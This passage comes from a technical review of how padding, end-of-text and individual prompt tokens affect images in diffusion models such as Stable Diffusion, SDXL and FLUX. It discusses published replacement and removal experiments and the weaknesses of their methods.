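| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

The paper gives no KID for SDXL. Researchers often multiply KID by 100 or 1,000, and the paper doesn't state which scale it uses, so its values can be compared with each other but not with those in other papers.

In the three models with frozen encoders, removing the contextual pads changes almost nothing, and the CLIP score stays practically the same. Images generated from the contextual pads alone score almost as low as images from clean pads. The diffusion model can therefore do without whatever these encoders leave at the padding positions. However, KID and the average CLIP score would barely change if the background of every picture changed but the overall mix of backgrounds stayed the same.

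LLaMA-UNet shows the opposite pattern. Its pads-only images are much closer to the originals than its prompt-only images and have a higher CLIP score. Yet removing the pads lowers the CLIP score only slightly, so the images still match their prompts fairly well, but as a set they look different from the originals.

In LDM, removing the padding tokens has a small effect (0.88), but the padding tokens alone still produce images with a high CLIP score. The padding and prompt tokens are therefore largely redundant with each other, and a removal test alone would not have revealed most of the content in the padding tokens.

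More recent work supports the result for frozen encoders. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1-schnell and FLUX.2 Klein, whose encoder is the language model Qwen3. They replaced each word's vector with the average of its vectors from unrelated sentences where it appeared at the same position, and filled the padding positions with vectors from an empty prompt. This removed information about the other words from each word's vector, and all information about the prompt from the padding.

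In blind comparisons by a vision-language model, the resulting images did about as well as ordinary ones. For simple prompts, averages that ignored position were often good enough. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the padding, because the word vectors changed along with it. But such results would be unlikely if these models needed contextual padding from the encoder, and the FLUX.2 results extend the finding to a model whose encoder is a large language model.

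### Frozen and trained encoders

Toker and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups of models to training. When developers train a text encoder together with the diffusion model, they use errors in the image to adjust the encoder's weights through every token position, including the padding. The encoder can then learn to put useful content in the padding, whereas a frozen encoder can't learn from these errors because its weights don't change.

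The comparison between models is weak evidence for this explanation. LDM and LLaMA-UNet are the only two models with trained encoders, but they are also the only two that use BERT or LLaMA, so the kind of encoder might explain the difference just as well.

An experiment within LLaMA-UNet gets around this problem. Its developers adapted LLaMA with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves the original weights W unchanged and learns a correction ΔW to add to them. A scaling factor α controls how much of the correction the encoder uses:

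W(α) = W + αΔW

The encoder is the adapted one at α = 1 and the original LLaMA at α = 0. As Toker and colleagues lowered α, fewer pads produced recognizable content. So the encoder learned from the image task, among other things, to spread content over more pads. Because the architecture stays the same throughout, this is better evidence for the role of training than the comparison between models. However, Toker and colleagues give only example pictures and no scores. The loss of content might also occur because the diffusion model learned to work with vectors from the fully adapted encoder, and it may handle vectors from a partly adapted one badly even if they contain the same content.

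The content in LLaMA-UNet's padding is very unevenly distributed. In another keep-only test, Toker and colleagues divided the pads, in order, into five equal parts and kept one part at a time, replacing the prompt tokens and all other pads with clean pads.

| Pads kept | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.30 |
| Second fifth | 0.23 |
| Third fifth | 0.17 |

They report no scores for the last two fifths. They name LLaMA's one-directional attention and the way the encoder represents position as possible reasons for the decline. One-directional attention can't be the whole explanation, because every pad comes after the prompt and can attend to all of it. An effect of distance from the prompt seems more likely. A test that replaced only the second half of the padding could therefore miss most of the padding's effect, even in a model that depends heavily on it.

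None of this rules out a role for padding later on, since the pads in FLUX take up content during denoising.

### Why the grouping of tokens decides the answer

Calling the pads in Stable Diffusion 2 unimportant is only correct if the EOS counts as part of the prompt. In a separate test, Toker and colleagues kept the EOS vector and replaced everything else:

| Model | CLIP score, full prompt | CLIP score, EOS only |
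|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

So a single position out of 77 gives a score close to the full prompt's, as expected from the EOS token's role in CLIP's training.

If an experimenter had counted the EOS as padding because it comes after the last word and describes nothing by itself, the pads-only sequence would have included the one vector that scores 0.31 alone. The experimenter would probably have concluded that padding carries the prompt, even with the same model and vectors. In the published test, the pads-only images from Stable Diffusion 2 scored almost as low as those from clean pads, which indicates that the EOS was grouped with the prompt.

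The term "prompt tokens" can be equally misleading. A successful prompt-only image from a CLIP model doesn't show that the vectors of the words produced it, because the EOS alone might have been enough. To find out, one has to treat the words, the EOS and the pads as three separate groups. This gives eight possible sequences instead of four, which is still manageable.

### Which token a model pads with

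Some models use the same token for end-of-text (EOS) and padding. *Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion fills the token sequence up to 77 positions with additional EOS tokens. The paper mainly uses version 1.4, whose text encoder is CLIP ViT-L. A published *tokenizer config* for that encoder also lists the EOS token as the padding token.

Later versions pad less consistently. Stable Diffusion 2 and the second encoder of SDXL use models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP. OpenCLIP's tokenizer pads with token 0, an exclamation mark. In *Correrct Transformers Pad Token*, patrickvonplaten showed that it turned the word "hello" into a start token, the word, an end-of-text token and 74 zeros. The Hugging Face version of the same tokenizer padded with end-of-text tokens instead. A member of LAION, the organisation that published the model, agreed that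 this was wrong and explained that the setting came from a copy of OpenAI's configuration. The member later asked whether people had come to rely on it.

SDXL uses both conventions. Clement reported in *different pad tokens across tokenizers results in errors* that its two tokenizers have different padding tokens and that this can break other software. A *tokenizer config* for the second encoder lists the exclamation mark as the padding token. The evidence for Stable Diffusion 2 conflicts. A *tokenizer config* derived from version 2.1 lists the end-of-text token, but OpenCLIP's own code would pad with exclamation marks.

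It is safest to print the token numbers that the pipeline sends to the encoder. In CLIP's vocabulary, the end-of-text token is 49407 and the exclamation mark is 0. The clean input has to use the same padding token as the padded prompt. If the contextual pads are exclamation marks and the clean ones are end-of-text tokens, the replacement changes both the token and its content, and you can't tell which of these changed the image.

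### Repeated end-of-text tokens in early Stable Diffusion

When a model pads with end-of-text tokens, the padding can function like the EOS. Every copy comes after the whole prompt and enters the encoder as the same token, so each can encode much the same content. Several papers from 2024 found this in early versions of Stable Diffusion. They usually call the first EOS and the padding together "end-of-text tokens". In the rest of this section, "closing tokens" refers to the same group.

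A striking example comes from Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, who studied why Stable Diffusion draws glasses when the prompt is "a man without glasses". They set different groups of vectors to zero:

| Vectors set to zero | Glasses in the image |
|---|---|
| "glasses" | Yes |
| All closing tokens | Yes |
| "glasses" and all closing tokens | No |

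The word and the closing tokens are redundant here, since either can supply the glasses. But the evidence is a few example pictures, and Stable Diffusion often gives men glasses even when the prompt doesn't mention any, so it is unclear how reliably each replacement works. Setting all the closing tokens to zero also tended to change other parts of the picture.

Li and colleagues also found that the closing tokens are nearly copies of one another. Across 100 images, they rebuilt the matrix of closing vectors, which had around 70 columns, from an average of about eight independent components. The resulting images were nearly identical to the originals, with a structural similarity of 0.992 (1 means identical). In another example, they combined the vector for "glasses" with the closing tokens in one matrix. Removing the matrix's two largest components made the glasses disappear, but removing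 the 70 smallest did not. Content shared by so many vectors will survive the removal of any one of them, so replacing pads one at a time would reveal very little.

Zhuang and colleagues found that later pads are less exact copies of the first EOS. Similarity fell more steeply for "blue apple" than for "red chair", perhaps because later pads lose part of an unusual combination.

They also used replacement to find out which tokens an object's colour comes from. They encoded each object with and without its colour, then swapped vectors between the two versions. The colour still appeared when they removed it from the object word's vector but left it in the closing tokens. When they removed it from the closing tokens, objects with unusual colours, such as a blue apple or a black sheep, lost those colours. The main comparison covers only three prompts, but it shows that closing tokens can carry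 an attribute as well as an object.

Yi and colleagues tested the closing tokens on a much larger scale in Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing either the words or the closing tokens with zeros for 2,600 prompts. They scored the images with the CLIP score and with BLIP-VQA, in which a model answers questions about the image, such as whether it shows a blue bird.

| Kept from the prompt | CLIP score | BLIP-VQA |
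|---|---|---|
| Words and closing tokens | 0.3110 | 0.8999 |
| Closing tokens only | 0.2999 | 0.7467 |
| Words only | 0.2407 | 0.5392 |

The closing tokens alone do far better than the words alone. Replacing the missing group with random vectors instead of zeros gave the same ranking. Removing the words lowers the CLIP score by less than 4% but BLIP-VQA by 17%. One likely reason for the difference is that the text vector in a CLIP score is itself an EOS vector, so the score misses details that the EOS vector doesn't capture. The small gaps between EOS-only and full images in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2 may therefore understate what the words add.

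Yi and colleagues also tested the two groups against each other by combining the words of one prompt with the closing tokens of another, using 3,000 pairs of prompts. The images matched the prompt that supplied the closing tokens more closely (CLIP score 0.2758) than the prompt that supplied the words (0.2363). The closing tokens mostly determined the object and its shape. A colour or texture from the words sometimes still appeared, which makes sense because an object's colour or texture can change without changing what the object is.

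A variation of this test shows how the content gets into the image. Yi and colleagues swapped only the keys of the closing tokens, which affect the attention weights, only the values, or both:

| Swapped for the closing tokens | CLIP score, prompt that supplied the words | CLIP score, prompt that supplied the closing tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 0.3132 | 0.1875 |
| Values only | 0.2538 | 0.2628 |
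| Keys and values | 0.2363 | 0.2758 |

Swapping the keys left the image's original subject in place, but swapping the values alone shifted the balance towards the other prompt. Most of the effect therefore comes through the values, which attention maps don't show.

Under other conditions, words can still affect the image more than the closing tokens do. Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 400 prompts such as "a cat and a dog". They identified the animals in each image with an object detector that agreed with human labels in 81% of cases. With the full prompt, 1.5% of the images contained neither animal. Masking all five words raised that share only to 4%, so the remaining tokens nearly always produced at least one of the animals or a mixture of the two. But the share of images with two separate animals fell from 12.25% to 3%.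 When the researchers masked the second animal's name but kept the first, 89% of the images showed only the first animal.

The words have more influence here than in the swapping experiment, where the closing tokens had the stronger effect, because the closing tokens in the animal prompts already contain both animals. A single remaining word only has to shift the image towards one of them. In the swapping experiment, the words have to introduce an object that is missing from the closing tokens, which is much harder.

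These experiments mostly replace the padding and the first EOS together, so it remains unclear how much of the effect comes from each. Yi and colleagues found that earlier closing tokens had more influence than later ones. The number of closing tokens probably also matters, since a prompt like "a blue bird" has three words and 73 closing tokens. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to leave less room for closing tokens, the images moved towards the prompt that supplied the words. But repeating the words also strengthens their influence, so the shift can't be attributed to the reduced padding alone. A cleaner test would keep the words and the first EOS in place and replace only the copies after it.

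Even so, these results make it unlikely that frozen encoders always leave padding empty. Early Stable Diffusion has a frozen encoder, and its pads are near-copies of the vector that best summarizes the prompt. SDXL is harder to explain because its first encoder also pads with end-of-text tokens, yet Toker and colleagues place SDXL among the models that ignore their padding. Its pads may well hold content that the diffusion model never learned to use, or that adds nothing to what the EOS already provides.

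## Isolating and removing single prompt tokens

The padding experiments replaced tens or hundreds of vectors at a time, but the splice from *Padding Tone* also works for a single word or word fragment. It puts clean pads in every position the experimenter wants to empty. Kaplan and colleagues used it on FLUX and found that one fragment of a word is often enough to produce the whole object, while the other fragments produce nothing like it. They also found that other words in the prompt can give a word's vector the wrong meaning, and that replacing it with a vector from a neutral phrase usually corrects the picture.

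### Testing one word piece at a time

To find out which token in "pelican" makes the model draw the bird, Kaplan and colleagues kept only one of its three tokens, "pe", "lic" and "an", at a time. Only "lic" produced an image of a pelican.

The letters "lic" have nothing to do with birds, so this vector must have got its content from the neighbouring pieces during encoding. The pooled CLIP vector was the same in all three runs, but "pe" and "an" did not produce a pelican, so the pooled vector was not enough by itself. It may still have contributed to the pelican in the "lic" run.

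For the full experiment, Kaplan and colleagues took 1,053 prompts from the test collections DrawBench and Parti and used five seeds for each. GPT-4o divided the prompts into lexical items, meaning single words or fixed expressions such as "hot air balloon". "Broken mirror" counts as two items because "broken" only describes the state of the mirror. This gave 4,864 different items, and they kept the 3,891 nouns, proper nouns and adjectives. The main image model was FLUX-schnell, and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-72B judged the images. Its instructions allowed a "yes" only if all the images fitted the description, but an image that was merely related to the description counted as fitting.

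For 89% of the items, at least one token was enough by itself. This is less surprising because many items have only one token. Kaplan and colleagues mention 6,966 tokens for the 4,864 items, so if they counted each item once, at least 57% of the items were single tokens. For those items, the result only means that the word is still enough when the rest of the prompt is removed.

When an item had several tokens, 52% of those tokens did not produce it. One or two tokens were usually enough, and longer items had more tokens that failed. In FLUX-dev, a related model, 45% of the tokens failed.

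Tokens that work only in combination were rare. About 1.3% of all items had no sufficient token but appeared when all their tokens were present. Most other items without a sufficient token did not appear even with all their tokens present.

The encoder's vectors often do encode these missing objects. Kaplan and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes, inserting the vectors of such items into a second T5 prompt that asked for a description. T5's decoder then wrote the answer, which was accurate in 67% of cases. For "tuba", T5 described an instrument played by blowing into a mouthpiece, although FLUX could not draw it from the same vectors. A failed keep-only test therefore shows that the diffusion model can't produce the object from a vector, but the vector may still encode the object.

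### Which piece carries the word

Spelling is a poor guide to which token will work. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "gate" is enough for the whole expression, as is "T" in "T-shirt". Tokens that look less like the full word tend to fail more often. Kaplan and colleagues measured this by edit distance, the number of letter insertions, deletions or changes needed to turn one string into another, and found a correlation of −0.44 with success, which is too weak to choose tokens by.

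The vectors are a much better guide. A simple linear classifier, trained on the vectors and the judge's verdicts, correctly classified 83% of held-out tokens. This is useful because testing each token separately requires generating a new set of images. However, the classifier will also have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

Spingarn and colleagues provide separate evidence that the vector for a piece of a word depends on the rest of the word. T5 splits "housework" and "workhouse" into the same two pieces. Averaging the vector for "house" over all sentences containing that token removes the difference between the two words, but averaging only over sentences with "housework" preserves it. For more complex prompts, the averages had to keep the pieces of a word together. T5 splits about 32% of the words in COCO captions.

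### Removing the pieces that fail alone

A token that fails alone may still matter in combination, so Kaplan and colleagues also ran a removal test. In each prompt, they replaced all the tokens that had failed alone and kept the rest. Across 339 prompts, the share of images that didn't match the prompt fell from 16.5% to 13.0%, which they describe as a 21% reduction in errors. They suggest that the model follows the informative tokens more closely once the others are gone.

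The result is good evidence that the removed tokens are redundant. The percentages correspond to 14 prompts that removal repaired and two that it broke. The improvement is also unlikely to be due to chance alone. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

The reason for the improvement is much less certain, because Kaplan and colleagues report no control that removed random tokens. FLUX might do better with fewer text vectors, whichever ones the experimenter removes. A control should therefore remove the same number of random tokens as the real test removes.

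It also matters where the random tokens come from. If they come from the same words, some will be pieces like "lic", and the images will probably get worse. That would confirm that the selection avoided important tokens, but explaining the improvement would require removing other tokens that the image can do without, such as articles. If removing "a" and "the" also brought the failure rate down to 13%, the gain would have little to do with uninformative word pieces.

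Qwen2-VL both selected the tokens and scored the final images, which adds to the uncertainty. If it is biased toward certain kinds of images, that bias could have affected both steps. Until someone runs the missing controls, it is reasonable to conclude that removing these tokens does little harm, but not that removing them in particular makes FLUX more accurate.

### Content that crosses from one word to another

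A keep-only test can also show whether one word's vector contains information from another word. Kaplan and colleagues made two images for each item. For the first, they encoded the whole prompt and kept only the item's vectors. For the second, they encoded the item by itself. They counted a transfer from "table" to "pool" if a table appeared in the first image but not in the second. The second image is a control, because people often put tables next to pools, so a table might appear even if the word "table" had no influence.

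Kaplan and colleagues found a transfer in 1,699 of 15,950 pairs (10.65%). Many such transfers are desirable. In "a portrait of an old man", for instance, the vector for "man" should contain something of "old". When they left out pairs that belong together in this way, they found unintended transfer in only 6.5% of cases.

Both figures are sensitive to the judge's errors. Suppose the judge wrongly detects a table in 5% of images. Even with no transfer, it would detect a table in the first image but not the second for 4.75% of pairs (0.05 × 0.95). One could estimate this error by counting the opposite cases, where the judge detects a table only in the image made without context.

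The test can also miss real transfers, because it detects them only when the other object appears in the image. Given the prompt "A standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX drew a zebra crossing. The contextual vectors for the zebra alone also produced a crossing, while the same words encoded without the bus station produced the animal. The bus station had clearly changed the meaning of "zebra", but the test could miss this because an image of a crossing doesn't have to contain a bus station.

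Kaplan and colleagues studied this kind of mistake separately, using 110 prompts in which FLUX misread an ambiguous word even though human annotators had confirmed that the intended meaning was clear. Another example is "bats fly around a baseball stadium", which can produce baseball bats. In 93% of cases, the word's contextual vectors alone produced the wrong meaning, while its vectors encoded without the misleading context produced the right one. The mistake therefore usually happens in the text encoder, before denoising starts.

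This suggests a simple repair. The experimenter encodes "standing zebra" separately, inserts the resulting vectors in place of the original ones and leaves the rest of the encoded prompt alone. Encoding the word together with its modifier keeps the information that the zebra is standing. Kaplan and colleagues compared this with RAG-Diffusion, a method that assigns each object a box in the image and restricts attention to it. The table gives the share of prompts with the wrong meaning:

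| Model | Ordinary run | RAG-Diffusion | Swapped representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-schnell | 94% | 43% | 14% |
| FLUX-dev | 79% | 39% | 20% |

Kaplan and colleagues selected these prompts for their errors, so the first column does not measure how often FLUX misreads ordinary prompts. This selection also means that a few errors would probably disappear in any new run, but a fall from 94% to 14% is far too large for that to be the main explanation. Because everything else the encoder produced stayed the same, the fall is strong evidence that the vectors at the ambiguous word cause the error.

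The same technique lets a user choose between two meanings of an ambiguous prompt. Someone who asks for "a crane in the field" can insert a vector for either the bird or the construction machine. The image showed the chosen meaning in 95% of tests.

These scores only measure whether the ambiguous word came out right. They would not reveal that the bus station had disappeared, and an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggests that such losses can happen. Chen and colleagues also tried a swap on their 400 two-animal prompts. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" contains some of the cat, so they replaced it with the vector for "dog" from "a photo of a dog":

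| Animals in the image | Original vector | Swapped vector |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 46.00% | 44.00% |
| Only the second | 20.00% | 30.25% |
| Both, as separate animals | 12.25% | 7.00% |

The swap reduced the bias toward the first animal, as intended. The ratio of images with only the first animal to images with only the second fell from 2.30 to 1.45. But images with both animals, which the prompt described, became rarer, so some of the context in the original vector was evidently useful.

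A swapped vector can also carry the wrong position. Spingarn and colleagues found that one can accurately infer a token's position in the prompt from its vector, and that image models use this information to distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". Chen and colleagues' phrase avoids the problem because "dog" is the fifth word in both "a photo of a dog" and "a cat and a dog". In the zebra repair, "standing zebra" comes from a shorter text than the original prompt. FLUX still drew the right animal, but keeping the position the same would be safer for prompts about spatial relations.

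### Differences between T5, CLIP and Gemma

The pelican result depends on the text encoder. Kaplan and colleagues repeated parts of the study with SDXL-Turbo and SANA, whose encoders pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

| Model | Encoder | Items without a sufficient token | Usual place of the sufficient token | Pairs with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-schnell | T5 | 11% | Varies | 10.65% |
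| SANA | Gemma | 11% or less | Last token of the item | 17.45% |
| SDXL-Turbo | CLIP | 55% | Last token of the item | Not reported |

In CLIP and Gemma, only the last token of a word has access to the whole word, so experimenters using these encoders can usually start with that token. In T5, a token in the middle of a word can also attend to the tokens after it.

The encoder's direction also affects transfers between words. Given "a black baseball hat with a flame decal on it", SANA's vector for "hat" took in content from "black baseball", and its vector for "decal" from "flame", but nothing passed the other way. SANA had more transfers overall than FLUX. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that one-directional encoding is the reason, although the two models differ in many other ways.

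The high failure rate for CLIP has to do with its end-of-text token (EOS). When an experimenter keeps only "skateboard", a clean pad replaces the EOS, so the diffusion model no longer receives the vector that normally summarizes the prompt. In SDXL-Turbo, 62% of the images made from the EOS alone matched the prompt, compared with 73% for the full prompt. *STEDiff* (2026) likewise reports that a single end-of-text token in Stable Diffusion can produce an image similar to the original.

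A word that fails on its own in a CLIP model may therefore still affect the image in an ordinary run, where the EOS is present. For example, Chen and colleagues' masking experiment, described earlier, kept the EOS and padding in place, and the one animal name left unmasked largely determined which animal appeared. For CLIP models, it makes sense to test each word both with and without the original EOS.

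SANA has no comparable effect, although its text encoder, Gemma, also encodes in one direction. One-directional encoding alone therefore can't explain why the EOS token dominates, and CLIP's training is the more likely cause.

### Testing words for relations

Kaplan and colleagues tested only nouns and adjectives, because a judge can look for them in an image. In *LINA*, Yu and Lu (2025) applied token replacement to verbs such as "hits" and prepositions such as "on". Their prompts describe simple physical situations, for example a coloured ball on a mirror. They replaced the tokens' vectors with those at the same positions in an encoded empty prompt.

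They scored texture alignment, the share of images that correctly show what the prompt names, such as the ball, and physical alignment, the share that correctly show what should follow from it, such as the ball's reflection.

| Vectors replaced | Texture alignment | Physical alignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 80.4% |
| Relation words | 91.8% | 5.2% |
| Objects and attributes | 3.1% | 92.5% |

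Yu and Lu conclude that the encoded prompt holds separate representations of texture and physics. The second row shows that the relation words matter a great deal, since removing them hardly affected the objects. But without "on", the ball may no longer be on the mirror, so there is no reason to expect the reflection. The result fits a simpler explanation, that the preposition controls where the objects are and the model generates the reflection based on their positions.

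The last row is harder to interpret because physical alignment rose to 92.5%, above its ordinary level of 80.4% in the first row, even though the objects had mostly disappeared. Yu and Lu's test for mirrors normally requires the reflection to match the object. They explain that the model still drew a reflection-like texture without the specific object, so the two percentages seem to measure different things.

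They also turned the replacement into an adjustment of variable strength. If c is the encoded prompt, u the encoded empty prompt and M a mask that selects the relation words, the new sequence is

c′ = c + γM(c − u)

With γ = 0, nothing changes. With γ = −1, the relation words receive the vectors from the empty prompt, as in the replacement test. Positive values strengthen the relation words. *LINA* combines this adjustment with two other changes to the generation process and trains a small network to choose the adjustment's strength for each prompt. On a subset of Winoground, a set of captions that use the same words in different orders, the complete method succeeded in 79.5% of cases, compared with 60.2% without the adjustment. This comparison removes nothing from the prompt, and its result supports the idea that relation words influence the layout.

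### Deleting a word from the prompt

Deleting a word before encoding, like any change of wording, also alters the vectors and positions of other words, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that word's token.

With the zebra prompt, the image depends on whether the other words are removed before or after encoding. Encoding the full prompt and then replacing everything except "standing zebra" with clean pads produces an image of a zebra crossing. Deleting the same words before encoding produces an image of the animal. Both methods remove the bus station's own vectors, but the first keeps its influence on the vectors for "standing zebra".

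In the notation of the first section, with S for the word's positions and Y(deleted) for the outcome of the shortened prompt, we can write the effect of deletion as a sum:

Y(all) − Y(deleted) = [Y(all) − Y(all without S)] + [Y(all without S) − Y(deleted)]

The first bracket is the removal effect. The second contains everything else that deletion changes, mainly the word's content encoded at other positions, plus any effect of the shift in position. The two brackets can have opposite signs, so a deletion that leaves the image unchanged doesn't prove that the word's own vector has no effect. Running all three versions with the same seed measures both brackets and requires only one extra image.

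Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, study individual attention heads in Stable Diffusion by deleting one prompt word at a time. They keep the seed fixed and record the cross-attention activations throughout denoising. For each head, they compare how its contributions are distributed over the tokens before and after the deletion. The divergence between the two distributions gives a "spike score", which is high for heads whose behaviour changes sharply. They report that heads specialize and that the patterns vary over the denoising steps.

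A score for each head can show where in the network a change occurs, which an image comparison can't do. But deleting a word also re-encodes the later words, so a high score may reflect the missing word, the altered vectors of other words or a shift in position. After the first steps, the two runs are also working on different latents, and the heads respond to that difference too. The first denoising step is easier to interpret because both runs start from the same noise.

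Part of a divergence can also come from simple arithmetic. Take the invented head from the section on attention maps, which gave 0.70 of its attention to the start token, 0.20 to "pelican" and 0.10 to "lake". If "pelican" disappears and nothing else changes, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.875 and 0.125. One common measure for comparing distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

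D(Q‖P) = Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

where P holds the weights before deletion and Q those after it. Here D = −ln(1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.22. For a deleted word with weight w, this measure can never be lower than −ln(1 − w). With such a score, a head that paid a lot of attention to the word would get a high value automatically, even if its treatment of the other words stayed the same. To avoid this, one can leave out the deleted word, rescale the remaining weights in both runs so that they sum to one, and then compare them.

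Changing words in a prompt can still help check other measures of a word's importance. *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023) edits real photographs by changing words in their descriptions, then measures the pixel distance between the original and edited images. It compares this distance with the attention map and with conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a word and an image share beyond what the rest of the description provides. Conditional mutual information correlated better with the pixel distance. In some cases, the new word seemed to have no effect on the image, as one would expect if the rest of the description already implied the original word.

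Outsiders can't access the vectors in closed models, so they can only reword the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues ran their 110 ambiguous prompts on Google's Nano Banana and changed the misleading context, for example from a baseball stadium to a football stadium. They counted an error if the bats became animals only after the change. They found errors for 26% of the prompts, and for 42% of those in which the ambiguous word came after the misleading one. The prompts were chosen because FLUX made mistakes on them, so Nano Banana's lower error rate doesn't show that it is generally better at avoiding such errors. The effect of word order would be consistent with a one-directional text encoder, but rewording alone can't show whether the error arises in the encoder or later, during image generation.

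## Replacing tokens inside the diffusion model at each step

The tests so far replaced vectors once, after text encoding. In a joint-attention model such as FLUX, a clean pad inserted then can pick up information about the prompt again during denoising. In-process replacement prevents this by overwriting the pad before every attention block at every step. Using this procedure, Toker and colleagues found that FLUX's padding contributes almost nothing when it leaves the text encoder but gains content related to the prompt during denoising. The finding is probably right, but the paper doesn't specify two details of the procedure that affect what the scores mean.

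### When one replacement is enough

In a cross-attention model, every layer computes its keys and values from the same matrix of token representations, C:

K = CW_K, V = CW_V

Each layer has its own W_K and W_V, but no layer changes C. Let C′ be C with clean pads at the chosen positions. Encoder-output replacement gives the network C′ at the start, and every layer uses it at every step. In-process replacement starts from C and swaps in vectors from the pad-only run before each layer. The text vectors in that run never change either, so the swapped-in vectors are the encoder's original clean pads, and the layer again uses C′. The two procedures therefore perform the same computation and, with the same noise, give the same image.

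In SDXL or Stable Diffusion 2, in-process replacement therefore takes more work and adds no information. It is still a good way to test code. If the two procedures give visibly different images in a cross-attention model, the code has an error. For instance, the splice may have missed a layer, or the two scripts may treat the pooled embedding differently.

The equivalence holds only when the replacement covers all layers and all steps. Replacing a token in only the first ten steps is a different test, even in a cross-attention model.

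In joint attention, the text vectors change in every block. Leaving out normalization and the other parts of the block, the update at text position i is

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

where j runs over all text and image positions. Suppose a clean pad gives 10% of its attention to "pelican" in every block, and that the value vector of "pelican" supplies one unit of pelican content each time. The pad holds nothing at first, 0.1 units after one block and a full unit after ten. From the second block on, the image can read pelican content from a position that the experimenter had emptied. In-process replacement sets the pad back to its clean value before each block, so the image never reads what the pad has gathered.

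### The procedure step by step

The procedure needs two runs side by side. Run A makes the altered image, and run B processes an input made only of padding. S is the set of prompt positions to keep.

```
h = token vectors of the padded prompt
c = token vectors of an all-padding input
pA, pB = pooled vectors for runs A and B
imageA = imageB = noise from the same seed

for each denoising step:
    textA = copy of h
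    textB = copy of c
    xA, xB = image tokens of imageA, imageB

    for each attention block:
        for each position i outside S:
            textA[i] = textB[i]          # the splice
        textA, xA = block(textA, xA, pA)
        textB, xB = block(textB, xB, pB)

    imageA = update imageA using xA
    imageB = update imageB using xB

decode imageA
```

S contains the padding positions in a keep-only test of the padding, and the prompt positions in a removal test. *Padding Tone* pairs the replacement of prompt tokens with the formula that keeps them, and vice versa, so anyone reproducing its experiment should follow its wording here rather than its formula references. In FLUX's single-stream blocks, text and image tokens form one sequence, so the splice must apply only to the text positions.

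The vectors that the splice inserts are less clean than the pads in the earlier tests. In run B, the pads also attend to an image, the one that FLUX generates from padding alone, and by the later blocks they hold some of its content. They contain nothing from the prompt, but they may still push the altered image towards the picture in run B.

Run B depends on the seed and the settings but not on the prompt, so an experimenter with enough computer memory can store its text vectors once per seed and reuse them for every prompt. FLUX.1-schnell, the version that Toker and colleagues used, normally needs only four steps, which keeps the number of stored vectors manageable.

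### Why the padding in FLUX looked active

Toker and colleagues got the idea for the test from maps of the attention between each text token and the image in SDXL and FLUX. In SDXL, only the prompt tokens and the end-of-text token (EOS) had substantial attention in the main areas of the image. In FLUX, many pads did too, and their maps highlighted the main objects. A long middle stretch of the roughly 500 pads had low attention, and the researchers cut it from the FLUX plot to make the plot readable.

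The maps alone can't show whether these pads hold content or merely serve as attention sinks.

They also generated images with the usual padding and with none. Without padding, SDXL's images stayed much the same, but FLUX's often lost details. For the prompt "a compass beside a feather", FLUX with padding typically added textured paper with writing on it. For "a boy visiting a zoo", FLUX without padding produced vague animal shapes or hybrids, including a cross between a giraffe and a horse.

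The zoo images suggest that FLUX relies on its padding, but this comparison removes hundreds of positions along with their content. Every softmax then divides attention among fewer tokens, and the network processes a much shorter text sequence than usual. The missing positions alone might cause the hybrids. In-process replacement avoids this problem because it keeps the number of positions the same.

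### Results for FLUX

Toker and colleagues gave each altered image two CLIP-based scores. One compares it with the image from the ordinary run, and the other compares it with the prompt.

| Kept from the prompt | Similarity to the original image | Similarity to the prompt text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens and pads | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Prompt tokens only | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Contextual pads only | 0.76 | 0.23 |
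| Nothing (clean pads only) | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The gap between contextual and clean pads is the most informative result in the table, and it is far larger than the reported spread (± values of at most 0.036). When the researchers kept the same pads after text encoding, the images scored almost as low as images from clean pads. The content that raises the score to 0.23 must therefore have reached the pads after they left the encoder, unless another part of the procedure introduced it.

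Removing the pads has a modest effect. The match with the prompt falls by only 0.01, while the similarity to the original image falls by 0.10, so the changes are mostly in things that the prompt doesn't mention or that CLIP's text comparison doesn't register. Comparing the 0.10 drop with the same score for encoder-output replacement, where the pads can take in information again, would help show how much of it comes from keeping the pads clean throughout denoising. For that procedure, however, the paper reports KID and the match with the prompt, which don't compare individual pairs of images.

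In one example, the image generated from the prompt tokens alone shows the right subject, but according to the paper, a visual nuance such as "cozy" appears only in the image generated from the contextual pads. The *Padding Tone* project page has a nearly identical caption, but it gives the windows and the furniture in the background as the features that come only from the pads.

These two descriptions support different conclusions. If "cozy" is in the prompt, its own token should be able to supply it, so a pad that carries it has taken over some of the word's meaning. Windows and furniture are details that the model adds to fill out a scene. The second description fits the table better, because losing such details would change the image without making it a worse match for the prompt. It also fits the general conclusion Toker and colleagues draw from their examples, that the pads supply additional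 visual information while the meaning of the prompt stays mainly in the prompt tokens.

The table covers only FLUX. Stable Diffusion 3 also uses joint attention and a frozen encoder, so its padding tokens could take on information in the same way, but this is an inference from the architecture.

### Copied or evolving vectors

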